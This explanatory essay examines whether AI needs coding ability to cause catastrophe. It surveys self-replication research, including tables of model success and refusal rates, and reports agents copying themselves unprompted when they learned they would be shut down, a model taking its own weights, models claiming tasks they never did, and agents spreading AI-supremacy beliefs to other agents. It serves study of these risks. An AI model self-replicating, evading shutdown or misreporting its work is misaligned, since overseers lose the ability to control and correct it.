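# Does an AI need to write code to cause a catastrophe?

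## The claim and what counts as writing code

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one disagree about which abilities an AI would need first. One candidate is the ability to write code, which here means producing or changing working computer programs, as distinct from running existing ones. *Code Generation as an AI risk setting* (Not Relevant, 2022) is a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It calls the ability to generate software projects "both necessary and possibly sufficient" for takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's wishes.

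It's easy to read too much into that line, which is the tenth of eleven bullet points, contains the word "seem", and comes from a post mostly about how to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. In the traditional story, a robot whose only goal is to bake as many pies as possible learns to program, finds its own source code, copies itself over the internet and ends the world. Not Relevant argued that listeners balk at this because bakers and programmers are different people, and a machine that is both sounds very far off. A program that writes programs doesn't require listeners to imagine that combination. Engineers routinely keep spare copies of their systems, so an automated engineer with an open-ended task might well do the same. The post's main intended audience was software people. A year later, *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers* (Gros, Devanbu and Yu, 2023)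 reviewed the literature and found little discussion of AI safety at software engineering venues.

In the comments, a user called AprilSR liked the framing but worried that readers would wrongly conclude that AIs doing anything other than code are safe. Not Relevant, who wrote the "necessary" line, shared this worry and so did not believe that an AI without code is harmless, but thought the point would be easier to make later. Not Relevant also asked for the easiest existential catastrophe "that doesn't involve generating code at some point", saying that every candidate that came to mind seemed "pretty convoluted". In response, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a sufficiently charismatic chatbot, a user called mruwnik proposed doomsday devices that need no learning once released, and AprilSR proposed any reasonably general AI that developers keep making stronger.

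### Model, weights, harness, agent

The pie robot that "locates its own source-code" is a poor picture of today's AI. A modern AI model is a neural network, which is layered software with an enormous number of adjustable connections between the layers. Nobody writes its skills in by hand. In training, the network attempts a task, and an automatic procedure strengthens the connections that led to a right answer and weakens those that led to a wrong one. CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023) gives roughly this account of Hinton's life work, and in it Hinton says the biggest chatbots of the time had about a trillion connections. The strengths of those connections are numbers called weights. They hold most of what the model can do, and companies store them as large files.

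On its own, a language model turns text into more text and then stops. To make it do more, engineers wrap it in a harness, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a file editor. The model produces text that names a tool and how to use it. The harness carries out that action, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this as many times as the task requires. A model in such a loop is an agent. *November Inflection* (2026) credits the takeoff of AI programming to a model and harness together, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness". The physicist Max Tegmark said on Democracy Now! in July 2026 that chatbots that answer questions are yesterday's technology, and that an OpenAI agent had just spent four and a half days pursuing a single task.

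"Its own code" could refer to the weights, the harness, or the software that trained the weights. Only the harness and the training software are code in the usual sense. Yampolskiy (2015), a survey of self-improving software written before large language models existed, lists self-modifying code, self-modifying software and self-modifying algorithms as separate keywords.

### Why code looks like the missing piece

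People who find the claim plausible reason that an AI runs on a computer and can act in the world only through computers, unless a person acts on its behalf. It has only the tools its makers gave it unless it can program, which would let it build others.

The economics writer Noah Smith has held both positions. In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he listed ways humanity could die within a short time, from nuclear war to extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) to cause any of them. He argued that nobody would let a chatbot's text trigger a nuclear launch, and that a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon is repeating information a determined person could have found anyway. He also considered a scenario in which AIs rob a bank, pose as a research consortium and order proteins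 from a laboratory. He wrote that "all they do is talk" and that they couldn't do most of the steps in that scenario unless people built and trained them to.

Three years later, Smith had changed his mind. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he says he had overlooked that LLMs can also write programs, because "code is just a language", and an easier one to learn than most, since a computer can check whether a program works. His new worries include malicious updates to farm machinery software that lead to starvation. His top worry is that a terrorist will have an AI write one program to design viruses and another to break into automated laboratories and produce the viruses there.

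Smith's reversal is good evidence of how the claim seems to someone who believes it, but weaker evidence that it is true. He argued that the 2023 chatbots were harmless partly because an LLM could tell a person to do something but couldn't tell a robot. A harness, which human engineers write, removes that obstacle by letting an AI act on the world through existing software without writing any code. Even in 2023, Smith granted that it was "technically possible" for a model to talk people into destroying themselves. He thought this was unlikely, and that a civilisation so easily talked into suicide would destroy itself without AI.

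The idea goes back to at least 1951, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in a book review that a machine would probably cross the line from man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming". His sentence opens a collection of quotations titled *recursive self-improvement*, a term for AI improving AI, with each improved system better at making the next improvement. Good didn't specify in that sentence whether programming would make the machine superior or only show that it already was. The difference matters to anyone hoping to make an AI safer by keeping it from programming, because if programming is only a sign of intelligence, the AI would be just as intelligent without it.

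When an interviewer asked Hinton about systems that write and run their own code, he said that "one of the ways" they might escape control is by writing code to modify themselves. The interviewer then asked why people couldn't just turn such systems off. Hinton answered that the systems will be able to manipulate people, a reason unrelated to code.

The remaining complaint is that catastrophes without code are convoluted. Lone Pine, a commenter in the 2022 thread who was sceptical about AI risk in general, gave the most careful version of it. Lone Pine thought an early general AI might plausibly have superhuman coding ability and use it to hack the internet, but found nanotechnology and extinction-level plagues too hard to believe. However, Lone Pine also doubted that hacking the internet could finish off humanity, since much of the world is not computerised and civilisation is resilient.

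Others have argued for worrying about AI without mentioning code. Brookings quotes a 2014 warning by Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, out-manipulating leaders and developing weapons nobody understands. AI Impacts, a research group, sets out a numbered argument that AI endangers humanity by speeding up the invention of other dangerous technologies and widening access to them. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, which like the 2022 post aims to make a case that a broad audience will accept, finds "plenty of risk" in fast reactions, perfect memory and better planning. None of these is a worked example of a catastrophe without code, and the AI in the 2014 warning would very likely write programs to beat markets and invent things. But they do suggest that whether a scenario seems natural or convoluted depends on the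 audience, so the complaint that a scenario is convoluted is a poor guide to what an AI could do.

### A ladder from words to AI research

Mruwnik first responded to the challenge by asking what "generate code" means. Does a ready-made function that copies the AI count, like the one in a computer virus? Do programs that attack other systems count? What if the AI changes its own source code, or the code in the computer's memory? Mruwnik added that one could argue that changing anything in memory is in a sense generating code.

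Not Relevant set the standard at "something that can understand and write code at the level of a 10x SWE", programmers' slang for a software engineer who does ten times the work of an ordinary colleague. The answer also assumed that the designers had not given the AI a copying function "or other dumb things", which settles the virus question by assumption. This leaves unclear how to classify an AI that can write only thirty-line scripts, or one that can only use existing programs. A scale with several levels handles these cases better than a single threshold.

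1. Words or designs only. The AI produces text or a blueprint, and others act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, which Noahpinion quotes, is the standard example: an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The dangerous thing it has made is a string of letters.

2. Operating existing software. The AI clicks, types and sends requests to programs that other people wrote. Esben Kran, another commenter in the thread, gave the example of posting a job on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Kran expected a code generator to do it, but an agent with a web browser could fill in the form. Mruwnik's ready-made copying function belongs here too, since the AI has only to start it.

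3. Short scripts. These are a few dozen lines that join existing tools together. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the experiments of Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, who began by having them write small programs that collect information about YouTube videos.

4. Large new programs. Woolf's projects grew until he had agents porting scikit-learn, a standard library for machine learning, to another programming language. At Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, hundreds of agents on one project wrote over a million lines, as Willison reports. An elaborate attack program, meaning code for getting into or controlling a system without permission, would sit at this level. A simple one might be a short script.

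5. Changes to the software that makes AI. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors that its model Claude increasingly runs experiments, produces training data and writes and reviews code, and that each version helps build the next. Whether this can snowball is, for Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, still an open question.

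The ladder sorts individual steps, and a scenario usually has steps on several rungs. Yudkowsky's AI makes only a design, but it has to operate an email program to send it. If working out the design takes a large simulation, someone has to write that simulation, and in Smith's virus story the AI writes it. At each step, an existing program, a human helper or another AI might be able to do the work in place of new code.

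### Where the boundary blurs

Mruwnik's remark about memory describes how computers work. A computer stores programs as numbers, in the same memory that holds photographs and letters, and those numbers are a program only when a processor executes them as instructions. Many things fall between programs and ordinary data, such as a spreadsheet formula or a settings file that switches off a safety check, both of which make existing software do something new. Programmers rarely write the instructions that a processor executes. They write text in a programming language, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions. In mruwnik's widest sense, saving a file counts as generating code, so stopping an AI from generating code would require stopping it from saving files.

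Agents add another complication because they take plain language as instructions. In the Cursor experiment, planner agents drew up tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was done. A planner in such a setup could work entirely in English, and the result would still be a million lines of software. A message that would only be advice to a person works much like a program when it goes to a coding agent with access to a computer. An AI that outputs only words may therefore have the same effects as one that writes code, depending on who or what reads them.

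It is still easy to tell an email from a program such as a ported machine-learning library, and most of the argument about risk concerns things about as different as those.

### Where the "10x" test stands

When the thread appeared, Kran recalled a thought that had helped bring him into AI safety work. Copilot, an early coding assistant, was already writing 20% of his code, and he wondered what would happen next. Business Standard reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average daily volume of code per engineer over the three months to the end of that month was more than 45 times the 2024 figure.

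There is some reason to doubt these numbers. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing never defines a "contribution", that the figures come from internal records no outsider has verified, and that Anthropic sells the coding tool in question. Lines of code are also a poor measure of engineering, since a worse programmer can easily write more of them than a better one. When Anthropic's figure was still 80%, Der Spiegel (2026) reported that the company's developers had to check the output line by line because it too often contained inventions that didn't work.

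But people with no such product to sell describe a similar jump. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) dates the turning point to November 2025. Willison also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Whether that amounts to a 10x engineer who also *understands* the code is debatable. On output alone, the leading systems seem to have passed the 2022 test, and it would be odd to keep treating coding as an ability that AI lacks. The claim that an AI needs to write code to cause a catastrophe was reassuring in 2022, when AI lacked the necessary ability, but by late 2026 it is reassuring only about systems that developers have deliberately kept away from code.

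### Four readings of "necessary"

People who argue about the claim tend to slide between four versions of it, which need quite different evidence.

Taken strictly, the claim is that code-writing ability is *logically necessary*, so no AI without it could cause an existential catastrophe by any route. One counterexample would refute this, but it would have to end in extinction or permanent loss without the AI writing code at any step. A researcher writing in Scientific American describes a study of whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team judged it very hard, though not completely out of the question, and thought that even firing all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads would most likely leave survivors. So showing that an AI could cause a horrible disaster without code is not enough to refute the claim. Defending the strict version, however,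 means ruling out every route, even for AI systems far more capable than any that exist, and it's hard to imagine what evidence could do that.

A more modest version claims that code is necessary for one particular route to catastrophe, such as recursive self-improvement. This is closer to what Not Relevant wrote. The post's full phrase was "FOOM/takeover scenarios", where FOOM is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively fast. The question widened to existential catastrophe of any kind only in the comments. A chatbot that talks its way into power would not refute the claim about self-improvement. Refuting it would require showing that recursive self-improvement could work with a substitute for the AI's own code.

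Another version of the claim is that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe will probably be able to write code. The word "easiest" in the 2022 challenge suggests this version, and AprilSR, who rejected the strict one, didn't especially disagree with it. A counterexample can't refute it, since a route to catastrophe can be possible but unlikely. The prediction has become easy to make, because the most capable general systems all write code now. If one of their successors causes a catastrophe, it will almost certainly be able to program, even if it does all the damage by talking.

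Finally, some people mean that code is *worth withholding*. AI safety researchers used to advise developers not to teach their systems to program, because programming looked like the first step towards recursive self-improvement. This is a claim about policy, and the other claims don't settle it. If most of the likely routes to catastrophe require code, withholding it could greatly reduce the risk even though some other route remains. And if code were strictly necessary, withholding it could still fail, because a generally capable system might pick up programming from whatever else it learns, or get programs from another AI.

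## Copying itself to other computers

People can stop an AI model by switching off the computers it runs on. If the model has already set up working copies of itself elsewhere without human help, people have to find and stop every copy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the rogue replication threat model in 2024 to describe this danger. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

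Copying does no harm by itself, since idle copies mostly just use electricity. It matters because it would take away the simplest remedy for anything else an AI did, which is shutting it down. The robot in the pie story learns to program before it copies itself over the internet, but the evidence so far suggests that it could have copied itself with much less programming knowledge.

### The parts of a working copy

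A working copy of an agent has four parts, and the weights are by far the largest. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Air and colleagues used in their tests, has about 122 billion weights. They fill about 119 gigabytes, which would take roughly sixteen minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Running them requires an inference server, a program that loads the weights onto the machine's chips and answers requests. The copy also needs a harness, which lets it act, and instructions. Without instructions, it is a chatbot that does nothing until somebody sends it a message.

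The copy then needs a machine with suitable chips. Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two high-end chips this model needs costs $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, runs on a single older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Either somebody has to pay the rent, or the AI has to use a machine without its owner noticing. Access also has to last, since the copy would stop running if a bill went unpaid or an administrator found it and shut it down.

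| Step | Does the AI have to write new code? | What could do the work instead |
|---|---|---|
| Get weights that a developer has published | No | A public download or an ordinary copy command |
| Get weights that a company guards | Possibly an attack program | An insider, or attack software that already exists |
| Install and start the inference server | A short script at most | Free software with its own installer |
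| Move the harness and instructions | No | A copy command (the instructions are plain text) |
| Find a machine with suitable chips | Not if someone rents it; possibly an attack program if not | A cloud provider's website, or a person with an account |
| Pay for the machine | No | Money that people give to the AI or earn for it |
| Keep access for months | Probably, if someone is trying to remove the copy | A person who pays the bill and restarts the machine |

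Most of these steps are on the second rung of the ladder from words to AI research, where an AI operates software that other people wrote. Typing commands is arguably a kind of programming, since a command line accepts a small programming language, and agents often combine commands into scripts, which puts them on the third rung. But an AI that could only click and type could still rent a machine through a web page. It would need serious programming to get into a system without permission, or to stay there after people have noticed.

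### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits self-copying into four abilities: obtaining the weights, getting a copy to run on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access while evading human control. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% within ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so on 9 families.

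An agent with only a 7% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent try has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Whether that makes the score too generous depends on the task. An agent can fill in a sign-up form as often as it likes, but a company that catches it taking the weights probably won't let it keep trying.

The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed completely at an identity check like those banks use, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. The models often wrote a program to draw the card from scratch, but the result was far too crude to fool anybody. Writing code didn't help them pass, though a human accomplice with a real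 passport would have. The institute expected scores on this check to improve substantially as image generators improved.

Writing new code mattered more in the tasks that tested keeping access. In one of them, the agent had to build the control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification, which is real software engineering. Models were weak at keeping access and at getting copies to run on new machines.

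The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results over time for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. In a companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it said models were still best at the early stages (getting money and computing power) and struggled with the later ones. It added that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself, or that it would try to do so unprompted.

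The institute's tests are better evidence that a model can't copy itself than that it can. The institute reasons that a model that can't do every part probably can't copy itself in the wild. A company could use this to argue that its model is safe, but the argument assumes that the model works alone. A person could open an account for a model that fails the identity check. The scores may also understate what the models could do, since some claimed to have finished tasks that they had never started, and others refused to go on after noticing that they were in a simulation.

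### From one machine to another

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. Its first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), covered two models. An attempt counted as a success only if the new AI worked like the original, kept running and was separate from it. Some attempts took more than 30 steps of planning and action.

A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported a larger follow-up in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put 32 models in the same harness, told each to copy itself to a machine it could reach, and gave it ten attempts with no procedure to follow. Eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. Air and colleagues attribute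 the 70% to Qwen2.5-32B, a model about a quarter of that size.

The agents had to log in to the target, transfer the files, start the inference server and start the agent program. They worked through a command line and started programs that already existed. They had to do the troubleshooting themselves, which meant finding out which components they consisted of, which software the target lacked, and why something wouldn't start. Some also killed other processes that interfered, without being asked to.

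Pan and colleagues compared these results with the models' scores on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. Only models that averaged over 39 copied themselves, and success correlated most closely with scores for reasoning, language and following instructions. Coding, which LiveBench also tests, was not among the closest correlates. However, scores in different categories tend to rise together, and every model in the study could program to some degree. We can't tell from the correlation how a model with no coding ability would have done.

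The study's main weakness is that the agents already had access to the target, a virtual machine on the researchers' own server. But the study's definition of success was usefully strict. Pan and colleagues mainly tested models whose weights are public, because an agent that relies on a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI can copy only its harness. If OpenAI switched off its server, both the agent and the "copy" would stop.

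Pan and colleagues also set up a scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested for unprompted copying in more than 20 agents doing realistic jobs under operational pressure. Air and colleagues report that over half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to Kubernetes, software that runs a service across a group of computers and adds copies of it as demand grows. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes this kind of experiment, in which agents had to keep an AI service from overloading. Larger models in the same family tended to copy themselves more, but some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability kept adding copies.

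Adding copies is a normal use of Kubernetes, and these copies stayed on computers that the operator controlled, so this looks more like overeager system administration than an escape. Still, the agents only had to use deployment commands that engineers had already written, so copying can take very little programming.

More alarming behaviour has so far occurred only in special circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues also note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

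### Breaking in first

A May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed the advantage that Pan's agents had. An agent received one prompt telling it to break into a particular server, set up a working model and harness there, and start them. A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests.

The researchers couldn't test whether Claude or GPT models would copy themselves, because those models' weights stay on their companies' servers. Instead, the researchers had the Claude and GPT models copy Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files were already on the starting machine. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

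| Model | Weights it copied | Refusals | Successes in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 |
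| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% success rate that press coverage focused on, but in those 29 successes it installed a different, weaker AI, which isn't self-copying in the strict sense. The 16 successes of Qwen3.6-27B are better evidence of self-copying, and that model needs only one chip.

Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got a working copy going in only two. Opus 4.5 also got in every time, and succeeded in six runs out of 37. On these targets, breaking in was easier for the Claude models than getting a copy to work. The skills that improved so fast between versions were closer to systems administration, such as moving a very large file and getting an inference server to start. In 2025, the AI Security Institute had also found models weak at this stage.

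The study scored milestones rather than counting lines of code, so it doesn't show how much new code the agents wrote. They moved the weights with several standard copying tools, but the startup scripts differed from one copy to the next, so at least some agents were probably writing short scripts. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent noticed that the model was publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When a model's weights are public, the heaviest part of self-copying is just downloading a file that is available to anyone.

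Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The researchers stopped the process after 2 hours and 41 minutes.

For the number of copies to grow, rather than continue as a single chain, each copy has to produce more than one successor on average before somebody removes it. If an attempt succeeds a third of the time, as it did for Qwen3.6-27B, each copy needs to make more than three attempts. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell to 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third, so a copy would need more than 11 attempts at the second and more than 16 at the third. Those rates exclude refusals. At the third machine, the agent declined the task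 in 327 of 421 runs, so only about 1.4% of all runs there ended in a working copy. An AI that copies itself faithfully also copies its tendency to refuse, unless somebody trains that out, which is possible when the weights are public.

All of these rates come from targets that the researchers built to be easy. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences a real company would have, and each left login details where the agent could find them. The agents also knew the target's address. Air and colleagues think the most likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding machines that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into, but they didn't test this.

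Outside experts were mostly unimpressed by the novelty. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that the mechanism would be very familiar to anyone who has studied malicious software. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called it "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads itself between computers. Ordinary worms can do this without being able to write code, because a human wrote the copying function in advance. An AI adds the ability to cope when the next machine is different from the last.

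The experts' practical objections are stronger. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network should look suspicious, and Watkins thought that the most powerful models needed too many resources for copying to be feasible. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, and that a copy could run only in those places. They also point out that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company needs ten days to detect an intruder. That comparison seems a little unfair, since a typical intruder doesn't keep the company's most expensive chips busy. For very large models whose weights a company guards, the objections seem right for now. For a model like Qwen3.6-27B, they suggest that somebody would notice some of the copies, but not that all of them would be stopped.

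A criminal who deliberately launches such an agent can also supply the target list, the first machine, the money and any attack programs the agent can't write. The AI's own coding ability then matters even less.

### Copying by conversation

An agent's goal is often written in its instructions, and a page of text is much easier to move than a 119-gigabyte model. If one agent could persuade another to adopt its goal, the goal would spread without anyone copying a model.

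*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent had secret instructions to hold a belief and spread it, and it could only send private messages to its colleagues. The others could edit files and run commands. Two of the beliefs were fairly harmless, a devotion to whales and concern for the welfare of AIs. The other two were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. Another model wrote and rewrote the first agent's instructions over many rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that spread the belief best. After 30 turns, they counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief.

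The beliefs did spread, sometimes dramatically. In one run, a team of agents abandoned its work and started a project to translate whale song. It planned to contact whale researchers but couldn't because it had no email. Harmful ideas spread less easily. AI supremacy caught on among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. All the ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one colleague and had to rely on that colleague to pass them on.

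This is close to a pure case of the lowest rung of the ladder, an AI whose only output is words, but the agents it persuaded could do more. Some Gemini agents wrote small programs that pasted the AI supremacy text into every file they could find. Seriously harmful actions were still rare.

A second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, talked, and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea survived only if the new agent had written it into a file. As with copied weights, if one meeting in four passes the idea on, each infected agent has to meet more than four others for the number of infected agents to keep growing. In this setting, the researchers also tried messages that got agents to take specific actions, from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's documents. The best of these messages kept spreading at a steady rate over many meetings.

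Whether the idea persisted and spread depended heavily on the harness, which was ordinary software written by people. The harness gave each agent an editable file of standing instructions and loaded that file at the start of every session. Agents that had stored the idea there passed it on in 55% of their meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it in another file.

Ideas also changed as they passed from agent to agent. After several meetings, a message about the dominance of American technology had become a remark about the kind of computer the agents were running on. The idea of AI supremacy became milder when combined with the agents' default instructions to be helpful. Exact wording helped an idea survive, but many of the ideologies that did well over two meetings faded over longer chains of meetings.

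When the researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas, infection almost stopped, and it stayed that way when they evolved new messages to beat the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own instructions. Giving agents a job also protected them to some extent, mostly because it distracted them from passing the idea on.

The researchers then built an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This was the setting most like the open internet, and their text-only methods failed there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and the idea got lost among other posts. The researchers got moderate spread only by adding a conventional malicious program that overwrote the target's instructions. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no evidence that any were very successful.

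Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which seems fair. Their agents often had little else to do, and most of the tests used two models picked partly because they were easier to infect. But their messages came from a fairly basic procedure that nobody had optimised. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a self-spreading attack on unmodified agent software that people already use. It succeeded in 63% of trials on a closed test network and spread through up to five agents in a row, but isolating each agent in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, stopped it completely.

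### Personas that people paste

Text can also spread through people. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot personas that persuade their users to help more such personas appear. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found a pattern that grew quickly in April 2025, mostly among users of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. A user would report that their AI had "awakened", and soon the account would be posting manifestos in the AI's voice about spirals, recursion and consciousness.

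Many of these users spread two kinds of text. "Seeds" are prompts that bring out a persona of this general type in someone else's chatbot, and "spores" contain enough information to restore one particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and they worked about half the time. Users also moved personas to other companies' models, often at the AI's own suggestion. Someone who had never programmed could do all of this by copying and pasting.

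This evidence is only suggestive. Lopez collected the cases by hand from people who had posted publicly, so nobody can tell from them how common the pattern is or how many users tried a seed and were unimpressed. Many of the users were looking for this sort of experience, and the chatbots may have been telling them what they wanted to hear, without any tendency to spread. Lopez thought the behaviour had most likely emerged without a malicious plan, but left open that some of it was deliberate.

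Commenters disagreed about the word "parasitic". One argued that the users sincerely believed they were helping a sentient being in trouble, which would make this misguided altruism, and that studying the texts without the beliefs is like explaining Christianity as a text that infects people. Another replied that studying how ideas get copied is a good way to study religions, and that the personas that spread best will claim to be sentient whether or not they are. Lopez answered that the users' good motives don't change what the personas are doing. The first commenter seems right that an explanation has to include the users' beliefs, because nobody can predict which text will spread without knowing why people pass it on. But as long as people help, it doesn't matter much to the question of whether an AI needs to write code if they are victims or volunteers.

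### When the model stays where it is

A persona that spreads through pasted text is not copying itself under the definition used so far, because a human does the copying and no new computer starts running the model. Air and colleagues also treat self-spreading prompts as a different threat from models that copy themselves. The persona does not count as copying itself under Pan and colleagues' test either, since a thousand ChatGPT conversations with it would all end if OpenAI turned off the model.

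Something like this happened when OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably that month, but users campaigned to have the model back, and OpenAI restored it within days.

Lopez would instead treat the persona as the agent and the model as only the material it runs on. This distinction matters in practice because someone who wants to stop an AI from pursuing a goal cares whether a capable system is still pursuing it, and weights alone don't guarantee that. If Palisade's agents had copied the Qwen files without the prompt, they would have produced another idle chatbot. Opus 4.6 could in principle have passed its task to a Qwen model, which would have continued it without any copy of Opus.

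The two kinds of copying can also be combined. A user might download a public model, run it with free software and paste in a spore. The new machine then has all the parts of a working copy, which no company can shut down, and the AI has written no code. This isn't self-copying in the strict sense, but only because a human helped. Lopez expects personas to survive in public models this way.

Spreading through text has obvious weaknesses as a route to catastrophe. It needs a steady supply of willing people, and the personas that have found them so far mostly wanted company and manifestos. Text also preserves a goal less faithfully than a file copy preserves weights. *Mind Viruses* shows ideologies softening as they spread, and a plan to take over the world would have to survive more retellings than a fondness for whales would. Text doesn't transfer abilities either, so a persona that moves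 from a powerful commercial model to one on a hobbyist's computer becomes only as capable as the hobbyist's model.

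## Breaking into other people's systems

An AI that needs somebody else's chips, money or guarded weights may have to break into a computer system. Human intruders often do this without writing any code, although breaking in looked like the step of self-copying where new code was hardest to avoid.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion has roughly four stages. The intruder gets in, gains access to more of the system, keeps that access, and then does whatever the intrusion was for.

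Getting in is the stage of a break-in with the most alternatives to writing code. An intruder with a stolen password, or one that its owner carelessly published, can log in as an employee would. An intruder without a password can try to talk an employee into giving one up. Many organisations also run software with known flaws they haven't fixed, and often somebody has already written a program that exploits them. New code matters most when all these methods fail and the intruder has to find a flaw that even the software's maker doesn't know about. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

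The first account an intruder gets usually has limited access. The intruder can then look for passwords to accounts with more access, which people sometimes leave in files and messages. Another option is to misuse the tools that administrators use to run the network. If the owner guards those passwords and keeps the parts of the network well separated, the intruder has to find new flaws and write code to exploit them.

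An intruder can easily keep access to a system while nobody is looking, since an extra user account or an unchanged password is enough. Once defenders notice, they delete the account, change the passwords and rebuild the machines. An intruder who can write programs that the defenders don't recognise then has a clear advantage. This was one of the tasks that AI models did badly in the 2025 tests of self-copying.

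The attacker's aim determines what the last stage requires. Copying or deleting files takes ordinary commands. Locking a company's files for ransom takes a program, but criminals can rent one. Damaging a physical machine through its controls usually takes expert knowledge of that machine and sometimes purpose-built software. The standard example is Stuxnet, the program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site.

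### Intrusions without malicious software

According to the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) from CrowdStrike, which sells security software, 82% of detections in 2025 were "malware-free", meaning that the attackers used no malicious software. They used valid passwords, trusted login systems, approved connections between online services, and software that their victims got from suppliers.

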